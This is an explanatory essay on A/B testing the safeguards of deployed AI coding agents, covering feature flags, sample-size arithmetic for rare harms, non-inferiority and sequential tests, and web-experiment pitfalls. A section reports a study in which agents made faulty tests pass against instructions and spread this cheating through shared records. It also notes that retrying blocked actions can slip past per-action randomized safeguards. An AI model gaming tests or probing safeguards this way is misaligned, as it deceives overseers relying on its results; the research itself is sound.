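# Should the safety behaviour of deployed AI agents be A/B tested?

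## Feature flags, A/B tests and the safeguards of an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act on a computer. It can edit files, run commands, browse the web and send messages, often for long stretches with nobody watching. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, is one example. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the model's tools, instructions, memory and permissions. It also contains most of the agent's safeguards. A safeguard is any part of the agent or its harness meant to prevent harm, such as a prompt that asks the user's permission, a classifier that blocks dangerous commands, or a sandbox that confines a command to part of the machine.

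Feature flags control much of what a harness does. A feature flag is a setting, usually fetched from a company's server, that turns a piece of software behaviour on or off without a new release. The company can give different people different values and can assign those values at random. If it then compares the results, it is running an A/B test. Web companies have long tested page layouts and ranking algorithms this way. It is harder to decide whether to test an agent's safeguards this way, because the worse version may cause someone to lose their files.

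### One session, from start to command

When a developer starts Claude Code in a terminal, the harness first selects a permission mode, which determines what the agent may do without asking. According to Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026, an option typed at launch takes priority, then a settings file, then the built-in default. In recent versions that default is auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. In the older Manual mode, the agent asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Anthropic can also switch auto mode off from its own servers, in which case new sessions start in Manual mode.

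The harness also fetches its feature flags. Anthropic's *Environment variables* lists features that are missing when the fetch does not happen. It also notes that the first session after an installation could start in Manual mode on a plan that otherwise started in auto mode, because the flags arrived only during that session. The same person on the same machine could therefore have different safeguards from one session to the next, even with no experiment under way.

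Users can refuse the flags, and Anthropic's software then uses the default written into the code for each one. Turning off telemetry, the reporting of usage data, also stops the software from fetching flags, though a newer variable in Anthropic's release notes lets users make the two choices separately. Cline, another coding agent, keeps checking flags on its servers after a user turns telemetry off. Where turning off telemetry also stops the flags, a flag-based test misses the most privacy-minded users.

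Suppose the model proposes a force push, a command that overwrites the shared copy of a branch. The proposal is only text, and the harness determines whether to execute it. In auto mode, the harness first checks the user's own rules, which can allow an action, deny it or require a prompt. Next, with a few exceptions, it allows read-only actions and edits inside the project folder. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, which by default blocks force pushes, production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage and toggling a production feature flag. The model receives the reason for a block and can try another way. The user can lift the block, but must give specifics, such as which branch the model may force-push. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, the harness goes back to asking the user.

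An approved command may run inside a sandbox, where the operating system limits which files it can change. When a check cannot run, a safeguard can stop the action, which is called failing closed, or let it proceed, which is called failing open. Claude Code denies an action if Anthropic's server should review it but returns no verdict. It comes closer to failing open when the classifier is unavailable to review the finished work of a subagent, a helper that the main agent started. Claude Code still delivers the subagent's report, with a note to verify it.

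### How chance picks the version

*A/B Testing*, a review of 141 studies by Quin, Weyns and colleagues (2023), divides an A/B test into three phases. Engineers first design the test by choosing a hypothesis, a sample of users, a duration and the metrics that will decide the result. They then run both versions in the live system, with the sample split between them, and record what happens. Each group, together with the version it receives, is called an arm. Finally, they apply a statistical test and either release a version to everyone or plan another experiment. A careful team also sets guardrail metrics, which must not get worse whatever happens to the metric the team hopes to improve. Someone has to check a guardrail metric, so it is not a safeguard in itself.

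AI companies treat the method as a core tool. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that it was buying Statsig, which sells software for A/B tests and feature flags. In *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025), OpenAI credited the platform with a "central role" in how the company ships products, and put Statsig's founder in charge of engineering for ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. Crouse's *OpenAI Buys Statsig for $1.1B, Names Raji CTO of Applications* (2025) reported a price of $1.1 billion in stock for the firm, which had 150 employees. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude Code was sending operational metrics to Statsig at about that time, so two rival makers of coding agents were customers of the same small supplier.

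Random assignment usually works by hashing. A hash function turns any string of text into a large number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The software joins the name of the experiment to an identifier, such as a user's account number, and hashes the result. It then divides the hash by 1,000 and uses the remainder, from 0 to 999, as the bucket. In an even split, buckets 0 to 499 get version A and the rest get version B. The same user gets the same version every time, without anyone having to store a list. A new experiment has a new name, which reshuffles everyone. Since the bucket has nothing to do with a person's skill, employer or habits, the two groups are alike on average, and a difference in outcomes that is too large for chance must come from the version.

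That reasoning depends on what the identifier identifies. Take a customer with 40 developers who each open five sessions a day, with 30 reviewed commands per session. In one day this customer supplies one organisation, 40 users, 200 sessions or 6,000 actions. Smaller units look like more data, but each choice has its own trouble:

- **Organisation.** Colleagues all have the same safeguards, and an administrator can know which. The test has few units, so it needs many customers or a long time.
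- **User.** Each person has a consistent experience, but colleagues share code. If an agent in one arm breaks a file that a colleague in the other arm needs, the harm shows up in the wrong column. This is interference: the treatment of one participant changes the outcome of another, and the usual analysis no longer holds.
- **Session.** A user may learn to count on a warning that is absent the next day. PagerDuty, a company that sells incident-response software, used the session as the unit when it compared set-ups of a coding agent, but it gave the agent prepared tasks and controlled everything else in each trial. Live sessions by one person inherit the state that the last one left behind.
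- **Action.** Here the test can defeat the safeguard. Suppose a strict version always blocks a certain command, a lax version always allows it, and each attempt has an even chance of meeting either. An agent that tries three times gets through with probability 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5%.

For most safeguards the choice is really between users and organisations, and organisations are the safer one where people work on shared systems.

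### Other uses of the same flags

The flag that splits users for an experiment can serve several other purposes.

| Use | Who gets the new version | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test | A random share of users or sessions, often half | To learn which version does better |
| Staged rollout | A growing share, until everyone has it | To stop early if something goes wrong |
| Holdout | Everyone except a group deliberately left without it | To measure the effect of a feature |
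| Shadow mode | Nobody; it runs alongside the old version and the company records its decisions without acting on them | To see what it would have done |
| Kill switch | Nobody, once an operator flips it | To turn something off quickly |

AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* recommends releasing a new version of an agent's behaviour to 5–10% of traffic first, and expanding only if the quality metrics show no problems. It says A/B testing "uses the same machinery" as this gradual rollout for a different purpose, and needs separate metrics for each variant and a test of statistical significance. The guidance covers tool permissions and decision boundaries as well as wording, so it applies to safeguards too. Anthropic is currently rolling out one such safeguard, Claude Code's server-side review of actions, to some kinds of session.

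In practice, a rollout can be hard to tell from an experiment. In the talk *Agents Need Feature Flags* (AI Engineer, 2026), the engineer Sachin Gupta proposes holding a change at 5% of users and blocking it if their error rate rises more than 2% above the baseline. This compares two groups, and if the company picks the 5% at random, those users are in much the same position as the subjects of an A/B test. The difference is that a company rolls out a version because it expects that version to be better, whereas in an experiment it may keep people on a version it suspects is worse to find out how much worse it is.

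Gupta also warns about flags that the harness reads only when a session starts. If an operator flips a kill switch, a conversation already in progress will continue because it is still using the old value (stale state). He recommends checking the flag again at every turn and before each tool runs, for subagents as well as for the agent that started them.

### Which behaviours count

Permission prompts, automatic blocks, limits on files and network access, and the model's refusals clearly affect safety. So does the agent's degree of autonomy, which in Gupta's scheme ranges from suggesting an action, to preparing it for a person to confirm, to carrying it out. Changing the model can also affect safety, because models differ in what they refuse. Rewriting an instruction can too, and AWS calls it a common mistake to treat such edits as low-risk because they involve no code.

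It is disputed which behaviours count as safeguards, because users may rely on a behaviour that its designers never meant as one. Plan mode in Claude Code makes the agent write out what it intends to do, and normally blocks edits until the user approves. A designer could regard the plan's length and detail as a matter of convenience. Tane (2026) writes in *How I Use Claude Code* that his core rule is never to let the agent write code before he has approved a written plan, partly to save effort and partly to stay in control. Anthropic's training course describes the plan as a design review and discusses it under governance. Clarifying questions, which auto mode discourages, raise the same dispute. It is sensible to count a behaviour as a safeguard if users would take other precautions if they knew it had gone, whatever its designers intended.

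### Comparing, adding and removing

Experiments on safeguards come in three kinds, and an argument that settles one may do nothing for another.

*Comparing* means giving each arm a different safeguard when informed people think both are adequate. Claude Code, for instance, can have an action reviewed either by a separate classifier request or by the server as it handles the model's ordinary requests. If engineers had no good reason to think one of these safer, a random split would not knowingly leave anyone worse off. Medical ethicists use the term "equipoise" for this real uncertainty among informed people about which arm is better.

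*Adding* means giving a random group a safeguard that nobody had before. The other group keeps its existing safeguards but goes without a protection that the company could have switched on. The group with the new safeguard may also do worse, if false alarms lead people to approve everything.

*Removing* means taking away or weakening a safeguard for a random group of users. If the safeguard works, the company has raised those users' risk on purpose, and they may go on behaving as though the safeguard were still in place.

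Some changes are hard to classify as adding or removing a safeguard. When Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced that mode in March 2026, the default was still a permission prompt before every file write and shell command. Moving a random group from prompts to auto mode's classifier would remove one safeguard and add another, and whether the comparison is fair depends on how much the prompts had been preventing. The classification of a holdout can also change over time. Withholding a new safeguard from 5% of users is part of adding it, but once everyone else has had it for a year and the manual describes it as standard, continuing to withhold it looks more like removing it.

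One argument for experimenting is that a safeguard can look sound and do little. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's manual permission prompts. People may be clicking yes without reading, or it may equally be that most proposed commands are harmless, and we can't tell which from the acceptance rate alone. It matters more how often people catch the harmful commands. A randomized comparison is one way to find out whether users suffer fewer losses with prompts or with a classifier. A company that never tests its safeguards may keep a useless one for years and pass over a better one.

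However, an agent works with its user's files and passwords, so a weaker safeguard can cause the user to lose a week's work, or harm customers of the user's employer who have never heard of the agent. None of these people agreed to the extra risk, and most could not find out which arm of the experiment they were in.

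## What a randomized test can show about rare harms

Serious harm is rare in any one session, so a company needs a great many sessions to notice that a change has made it more common. The rarer the harm, the larger the test must be, and the more users it puts at extra risk. However, the test causes far fewer incidents than its size suggests, and the number of incidents barely depends on how rare the harm is.

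### From sessions to incidents

Suppose each arm of a test has n sessions, and a session ends in a specific harm, such as the loss of a user's files, with probability p1 under the current safeguard and p2 under a different one. If the harm is rare, the variance of one session's outcome (1 for harm, 0 for none) almost equals the probability of harm. The difference between the two observed rates therefore has a standard error, or typical chance error, of about √((p1 + p2)/n).

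In a two-sided test at the 5% level, analysts call a difference significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction. If the arms are really equal, that happens in 5% of tests. To have an 80% chance of crossing the line when the arms differ (80% power), the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Squaring 2.80 and solving for n gives the sessions needed per arm:

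n ≈ 7.85 (p1 + p2) / (p2 − p1)²

If one session in 10,000 goes wrong and a change doubles that rate, the company needs about 236,000 sessions per arm to detect the increase. If the starting rate is one in a million, it needs about 23.6 million. *Controlled Experimentation in Continuous Experimentation* (Auer, Ros and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar but rougher rule for A/B tests in general: halving the effect quadruples the number of users needed.

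Multiplying n by the extra risk per session, p2 − p1, gives the number of extra incidents to expect in the worse arm. If harm rises by a factor r, so that p2 = r × p1, the base rate cancels:

extra incidents ≈ 7.85 (r + 1) / (r − 1)

| Rise in harm | Sessions per arm at 1 in 10,000 | Sessions per arm at 1 in a million | Extra incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.5 million | 1.65 billion | 165 |
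| 50% | 785,000 | 78.5 million | 39 |
| 100% (a doubling) | 236,000 | 23.6 million | 24 |

The number of incidents needed to detect a doubling does not depend on the base rate, because nearly all the evidence comes from the incidents. The company needs a test large enough to expect about 24 incidents in one arm and 47 in the other. The chance error in the gap between two counts is about the square root of their total. Here that is √71, or 8.4, and the expected gap is 2.8 times as large. If the harm is rarer, it takes longer to collect the same 71 incidents.

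Suppose instead that the company skips the test and launches the worse version to everyone. Over 10 million sessions at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the doubling causes 1,000 extra incidents, against 24 in the test. But a test with 80% power misses a real doubling one time in five. If the company launches whenever the test misses the doubling, the expected total is about 24 + 0.2 × 1,000, or 224 extra incidents. Raising the power to 90% adds about eight incidents to the test but cuts the expected total to around 130, so a company that runs a test should avoid making it too small.

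Testing loses its advantage when the harm is very rare or the change is slight. A test does as much damage as an untested launch when the launch would reach only as many sessions as one arm of the test. If a change doubles a harm rate of one in a million, launching it over 10 million sessions would cause 10 extra incidents, while a test large enough to detect the doubling would cause 24.

This reasoning assumes that the company would otherwise have launched the worse version, which is plausible when it is comparing two safeguards that both look adequate. When it is testing a new safeguard, the 24 incidents occur in the group without it, and they are worth accepting only if there was real doubt about whether to give the safeguard to everybody. If a company removes a safeguard from random users only to measure its benefit, and never meant to drop it, the test prevents no harmful launch that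 could justify the 24 incidents. The formula also gives the same result whether the incidents are 24 lost drafts or 24 deleted production databases.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The formula assumes that sessions are independent, but they rarely are. If the company assigns whole organisations to an arm, the sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of sessions per organisation and ρ is the correlation in harm between two of them. For the customer with 40 developers and 200 sessions a day, one day's sessions and a correlation of only 0.01 give a factor of about 3, which means that detecting a doubling takes about 70 extra incidents instead of 24.

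The normal curve behind the formula also fits badly when there are few incidents. At the sample size the formula gives for detecting a tenfold rise, we would expect about one incident in one arm and eleven in the other. An analyst should use an exact test for counts that small.

Errors in recording incidents can do more damage than either. If users report one incident in ten, then 24 extra incidents in the company's records represent about 240 real ones. When the harm is very rare, false reports are even worse than missing ones. *The First Positive* gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 250,000. If a test for it gives one false alarm per 13,000 healthy people, only 4.9% of the positives are real.

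If an automated monitor wrongly flags one agent session in 10,000 and the real incident rate is also 1 in 10,000, doubling the real rate raises the flagged rate from 2 to 3 per 10,000. Detecting that takes 393,000 sessions per arm and causes 39 extra incidents. If the real rate is one in a million, doubling it raises the flagged rate from 101 to 102 per million. Detecting that takes about 1.6 billion sessions per arm and causes about 1,600 extra incidents. The number of extra incidents needed to detect a doubling is independent of the base rate only if somebody checks the flagged sessions and throws out the false ones.

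### Why "no significant harm" is weak evidence

Companies usually watch for harm with guardrail metrics, but a test that finds no significant harm may have been too small to detect it. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, considered misreading non-significant results a far greater problem in medicine than making too much of significant ones. Suppose a change doubles harm from 1 in 10,000 sessions, and a team tests it with 50,000 sessions per arm. The team should expect 5 incidents in one arm and 10 in the other, and about three times in four the difference will not be significant. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* points out that cutting the number of participants makes a non-significant result more likely without making the groups any more alike. If a non-significant result counts as passing the guardrail,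 a harmful change is therefore more likely to pass in a smaller test.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The company first sets a margin, the largest deterioration it would tolerate, and must then reject the hypothesis that the new version is worse by at least that much. A test that is too small will usually fail to reject it, and the change does not ship. An analyst can get the same answer by checking that the whole confidence interval, the range of effects that the data leave plausible, lies on the safe side of the margin. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, recommends confidence intervals to biologists who want to show that an effect is too small to matter.

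In December 2008, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration asked makers of diabetes drugs to compare heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths between patients on the new drug and patients on a control treatment. According to *Saxagliptin for the treatment of type 2 diabetes mellitus*, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio had to be below 1.8 for approval. If it fell between 1.3 and 1.8, the maker had to run another safety trial after approval. *DPP-4 inhibitors and GLP-1RAs* reports that most of the large trials that followed were designed to show non-inferiority to a placebo.

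The same margins indicate how large a test of agents would need to be. If two safeguards are equally good, ruling out a ratio of 1.8 with 80% power takes about 91 incidents across both arms, and ruling out 1.3 takes about 456. (The formula is 4 × 7.85 divided by the square of the ratio's natural logarithm.) At one incident per 10,000 sessions, 456 incidents would take about 4.6 million sessions. Confirming that a change is safe can therefore take far more sessions than detecting a harmful one, but it adds no harm, since the same incidents would have happened under either version.

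If the company states the margin only as an absolute increase, it may allow a much larger relative increase than it intended. Suppose it expects 1 incident in 10,000 sessions and tolerates an increase of 0.5 per 10,000, which is a 50% rise. If the true base rate turns out to be 1 in 100,000, the same margin allows harm to become six times as common. *Assessment of Noninferiority Margins in Cardiovascular Medicine Trials* found that recalculating the margins from the event rates that actually occurred changed the outcome of one trial in four. It suggests stating both an absolute and a relative margin.

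### Several guardrails at once

An agent can lose files, leak passwords or send messages to the wrong person, so one guardrail is seldom enough. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe how the music service Spotify combines its metrics. Its experimentation platform recommends shipping a change only if all of these hold:

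- at least one success metric is significantly better
- every guardrail metric is significantly non-inferior
- no metric is significantly worse
- no check on the experiment itself has failed, such as a check that the arms have the intended sizes

Schultzberg and colleagues show that guardrail tests don't need to be stricter when there are more of them, provided a change must pass them all to ship. Analysts who run many tests usually make each one stricter because every test is another chance of a false success. But an extra guardrail can't make a harmful change more likely to ship under this rule, though it does make a good change more likely to be rejected. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, it passes all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. In their simulations with five independent guardrails, a design that didn't correct for this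 approved a truly good change about a quarter of the time, while one that did approved it 86% of the time.

The correction divides the tolerated chance of a miss among the guardrails and the success test. With ten guardrails and an overall target of 80% power, each test needs about 98% power, which more than doubles the sample. Schultzberg and colleagues report that experimenters hesitate to name some metrics as guardrails for this reason. Spotify gives those metrics a weaker check, which blocks a change only if it makes them worse by a statistically significant amount. In the paper's example, the share of users whose app crashes gets this check. Schultzberg and colleagues concede that passing it is no evidence of safety, but defend it as a practical compromise that spares people from choosing a margin. That seems reasonable for a music player, but a test of an agent should state a margin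 for the rate at which it destroys files.

Even with a margin, the weaker check for whether a change is significantly worse is still worth keeping. In a very large test, a change can be both non-inferior and significantly worse, which is a good sign that the margin is too wide. Both checks depend on choosing metrics that track harm, and web companies have seen metrics improve while the product got worse.

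### Stopping early

A company that waits for all 236,000 sessions before looking at the data may keep harming people long after the answer is obvious. Checking every day with an ordinary test is also a mistake, because each check is another opportunity for a chance difference to pass the 5% significance threshold. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated a survey experiment with no real effect and tested the data after every 10 respondents, from 100 up to 2,500. Ordinary tests produced false positives far more often than 5% of the time, while tests built for repeated checks stayed below 5%. False alarms also reduce safety, because companies drop better safeguards and engineers who keep investigating faults that do not exist stop trusting the alarms.

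Walsh and colleagues (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, brought to A/B testing a kind of test that remains valid whenever the analyst chooses to stop. Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, developed one that suits rare incidents, because it uses only the arm in which each incident falls. With an even split and equally good safeguards, the next incident is as likely to come from one arm as from the other. After a incidents in the new arm and b in the old, making N in total, the analyst can compute the odds that the arms differ, starting from even odds and treating every possible split as equally likely:

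odds = 2^N × a! × b! / (N + 1)!

The analyst can stop the test once the odds reach 20. If incidents are equally likely in both arms, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the analyst checks. If the first eight incidents all come from the new arm, the odds are about 28 and the test can end. If one incident has come from the old arm, reaching 20 takes eleven from the new arm, and if two have, it takes fourteen. Busy and quiet days don't invalidate the result as long as they affect both arms equally.

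Stopping the test early prevents more harm when the change is worse. If the change makes harm ten times as common, ten of every eleven incidents occur in the new arm, and the test will typically stop after about a dozen incidents. If the change doubles the rate of harm, stopping early avoids few or none of the 71 incidents in the fixed plan.

Netflix's published detection times look much shorter than an agent company could hope for. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes a test that took 65 seconds to detect an increase in the delay before a video starts, and 11 seconds to detect a drop in successful starts. Netflix's earlier method would have taken 30 minutes or more. But people press play constantly, and the paper notes that the test is slower where events are scarce, as on a rarely used device. If an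 agent had 10,000 sessions a day in each arm and a base rate of one incident per 10,000 sessions, doubling the rate in one arm would produce three incidents a day across both, so collecting 71 would take more than three weeks. Users may also discover a missing file days after the session that deleted it.

Lindon and colleagues add a second stopping rule, which ends the test once the data show that any difference is smaller than the developer's stated tolerance. Without it, a test of two equally good versions could run forever.

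### When nothing has gone wrong yet

For the worst harms, a company may have no incidents to count. If the true rate is p, the chance of n independent sessions without an incident is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n, known as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular disaster, for any n above 30. After 30,000 sessions without an incident, a company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. To show that it is below 1 in a million, the company needs 3 million such sessions. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* extends the rule to other confidence levels, and at 99% the limit is about 4.6/n.

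The rule limits the rate in each arm but gives little information about the difference between arms. If neither arm has had an incident in 30,000 sessions, one safeguard could still be many times as dangerous as the other. The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed an incident. When a study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for it and how long they followed each patient. An absence of complaints in 30,000 sessions is much weaker evidence of safety than a check of every session that found no missing files.

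Treating the upper limit as an estimate can also mislead. Suppose a company has seen no harm in 3 million sessions with an old safeguard and none in 30,000 with a new one. If it bases its decision on the two upper limits, the new safeguard looks a hundred times as dangerous only because it has run for fewer sessions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such caution can backfire, and argues that "it is better to be candid than conservative". In practice, that means starting from what is known about similar safeguards and considering the whole range of plausible harm rates when making the decision.

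### When agents copy one another

So far we have assumed that each session's outcome depends only on its own arm. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that agents that read each other's work badly violate this assumption. Vaid gave agents programming problems, each with one faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code to suit particular test inputs, and told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models, and most of the agents used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

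When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. Each network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents, and no agent's work was labelled. Where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

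This would distort an A/B test of a safeguard against such cheating. If the company assigned agents in a network like this one by coin flip, 98% of the protected agents would have at least one neighbour in the unprotected arm (1 − (1/2)⁶). Cheating would spread between the arms and make them look more alike than they should. Suppose the base rate is one incident per 10,000 sessions, a weaker safeguard adds one more, and a quarter of the extra incidents happen to colleagues in the other arm. The company would then record rates of 1.25 and 1.75 instead of 1 and 2. It would need four times as many sessions to detect the difference, and would cause 94 extra incidents instead of 24. If it ran only the number of sessions originally planned, it would probably conclude that the weaker safeguard is fine.

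An A/B test can also understate a safeguard's value if the safeguard helps the arm without it. When the honest agents in Vaid's networks posted warnings about the faulty test, the cheating rate three rounds later was 12% instead of 30%. A safeguard that made agents post such warnings would therefore help both arms, and the difference between them would be smaller than the safeguard's full effect.

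It is unclear how far these figures apply to deployed agents. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Nor did the cheating always persist. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%, and no agent in the large networks cheated on the second problem. Switching safeguards mid-conversation therefore looks riskier for a test than switching between separate sessions.

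Assigning whole organisations to an arm limits these leaks but leaves few independent units. In one of Vaid's comparisons, cheating reached 34% in networks with randomly shuffled links and 26% in networks where an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of one another. The comparison included more than 9,000 agents but only 12 networks, and Vaid notes that the design had little power to detect such a difference.

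## How web experiments have misled the companies that ran them

Web companies run experiments because their engineers are bad at guessing what will work. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metric they were meant to improve. The designers of an agent's safeguards probably guess no better, which is a reason to test their work. But a test can give the wrong answer, however many users it has, if the metric rewards the wrong thing or the software loses the records that matter.

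The published cases come mostly from companies that caught an error, traced it and chose to write about it. *Datasets for Online Controlled Experiments* (Liu, Cardoso and colleagues, 2021) searched for public data from online experiments and found only 13 datasets, so outsiders can't tell how many errors went unnoticed.

### Worse search results, better numbers

Microsoft ran an experiment on its search engine, Bing, in which a bug gave one group of users very poor search results. Kohavi and colleagues report that queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads looked useful next to the results. Microsoft judged Bing's progress partly by its share of all searches and its revenue, so a team that followed those goals would have shipped the bug.

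Kohavi and colleagues explain the problem by splitting the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

The experiment's design fixes the number of users in each arm, so total queries depend on sessions per user and queries per session. A better search engine should raise sessions per user, because satisfied people come back, and should usually lower queries per session, provided that people are finding their answers and not giving up. A rise in total queries can therefore be good or bad news, so Bing made sessions per user a key part of its success criterion instead.

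An agent's usage splits in the same way, into users, tasks per user and commands per task. Suppose a task normally takes 20 commands, and a weaker permission check lets the agent break something in one task out of 20, which takes another 10 commands to repair. Commands per task rise by 2.5%, and revenue rises too if the company charges by use. Lost files would show up only if somebody had made them a metric. (OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when an A/B test favoured a harmful update to its GPT-4o model.)

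For most metrics, a longer experiment gives a more precise answer, but Kohavi and colleagues found that estimates of sessions per user barely became more precise over 31 days, because the variation between users grew along with the average. A more precise answer requires enrolling more users per day, which puts more people at risk if the test is of a weaker safeguard. It makes more sense to measure the damage directly, for instance by recording how often users restore deleted files.

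Ratios need particular care. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes a test on Microsoft's news site, MSN, that opened links in a new browser tab. The home page's average load time rose by 8.32% because people no longer needed the back button to return to it, so the fast reloads dropped out of the average. A safeguard can distort a ratio in the same way. If the agent runs 3 million commands and 300 do damage, the rate is 1 in 10,000. If a stricter check cuts this to 1.8 million commands, of which 225 do damage, there is a quarter less damage, but the rate rises by a quarter, to 1 in 8,000.

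A surprising gain can still be real. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) describe a new layout for ad titles that set off Bing's alert for suspiciously high revenue. Revenue had risen by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone, and the increase held up when Microsoft repeated the experiment. Other gains disappear on repetition. Dmitriev and colleagues report that one of Bing's main satisfaction metrics improved with a p-value of 0.029, but showed no significant change when the team reran the test with twice the traffic. A company can easily rerun a search experiment, but rerunning a test of a weaker safeguard puts a second group of people at risk, so the company should check its metrics and logging before the first run.

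### Effects that outlast the experiment

Some of Bing's experiments moved metrics unrelated to the change being tested. When engineers reran them with more users, many of the effects vanished. Kohavi and colleagues traced the problem to Bing's practice of reusing the same buckets of users for successive experiments. If an experiment changed people's habits, the next one to use those buckets started with groups that already differed (a carryover effect).

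In one case, engineers monitored two groups of user buckets for 7 days while treating them identically, then ran an experiment on them for 47 days. After the experiment ended, the gap in sessions per user took about three weeks to fade. In another case, a bug gave users a very bad experience, and their buckets had not fully recovered after three months.

Suppose a company removes permission prompts for some users, who get out of the habit of checking commands. It then tests a better classifier on those same users, with the same control group as before. If these users now lose files 30% more often than the control group and the classifier cuts losses by 20%, they will still have 4% more losses than the control group (1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04), and the company would reject a safeguard that works.

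Kohavi and colleagues recommend a new hash for each experiment, which spreads people with old habits evenly between the arms. Engineers can also apply the new split to the last few days of data from before anyone had the new version, and reshuffle if the arms already differ. However, that check works poorly for rare events. With 10,000 sessions a day in each arm and one incident per 10,000 sessions, an arm would have about three incidents in three days. An arm with twice that incident rate would have about six, and chance often produces a gap that large.

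A fresh split also doesn't help the people who were in the first test. If they have stopped checking commands, they may still be at greater risk after their prompts come back, so the company should keep counting incidents among them for weeks after the test ends.

Other effects fade during the test. In a four-week experiment that Dmitriev and colleagues describe, Microsoft's Edge browser showed some users a one-time tip about adding favourite sites. Clicks on those sites rose by 2.07%, but the team found no significant effect after the visit in which the tip appeared. Users could easily read an agent's new warning in the first week and click past it by the fourth, so a short test would overstate its benefit.

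Complete reversals seem to be rare. Kohavi and colleagues found no experiment in which a significant effect became significant in the opposite direction as users got used to the change. They see little value in extending a test that is significantly negative after a couple of weeks. The hope that users will adapt is therefore a poor reason to keep people on a safeguard that is doing worse.

### Arms of the wrong size

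When an experiment splits users evenly, its two arms should have nearly the same number of users. A sample ratio mismatch is a difference from the planned split that is too large to be due to chance, and it often means that one arm has lost some of its records. In *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in Online Controlled Experiments*, Fabijan, Gupchup and colleagues (2019) compare it to a fever, because many different faults can cause it. They found a mismatch in about 6% of a year's experiments at Microsoft. Vermeer's *Frequently Asked Questions* quotes that figure and another of about 10% for LinkedIn's experiments on users who had reached the feature being tested.

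Vermeer's page gives an example from a real test with an even split, which recorded 9,463 users in the control arm and 7,681 in the treatment arm. The total is 17,144, so each arm should have had about 8,572, and each was off by 891. The usual check, a chi-square test, squares that gap, divides it by the expected number and adds up the two arms:

891² / 8,572 + 891² / 8,572 ≈ 185

With a fair split, the result exceeds 12.1 only about once in 2,000 tests, so something had clearly gone wrong. The new version took about five seconds longer to load, which interfered with the tracking. Among the recorded users, 2.51% of the treatment arm did what the company wanted, compared with 2.48% of the control arm, a relative gain of about 1%. But if the 1,782 missing users all gave up while the page was loading, the true figure for the treatment arm was 2.04%, a relative loss of about 18%.

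Vermeer's *Taxonomy Of Causes* collects the faults behind such mismatches. Several of them have a close equivalent in an agent.

| Cause | On the web | In a test of a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Redirects | Only one arm goes to a new address, and users whose redirect fails leave no record | One arm runs commands on a separate server, and sessions that fail to connect leave no record |
| Caching | Devices send records in batches, so a version that generates more records sends its first batch sooner | A strict classifier records every block, so the company receives data from more of its short sessions |
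| Crashes | A new feature crashes the app on older systems, and the records are lost | A command that fills the disk or kills the harness also destroys the evidence |

A filter can distort an experiment as badly as a crash can. When MSN tried 16 cards instead of 12 in the carousel on its home page, engagement appeared to fall. Dmitriev and colleagues explain that the extra cards had made some people so active that the site's filter wrongly classified them as bots and dropped them from the analysis. After engineers adjusted the filter, the experiment showed a big increase in engagement. An agent that deletes thousands of files in a loop would also look like an outlier. If the company drops sessions with extreme numbers of commands, it may remove the worst accidents from the weaker arm.

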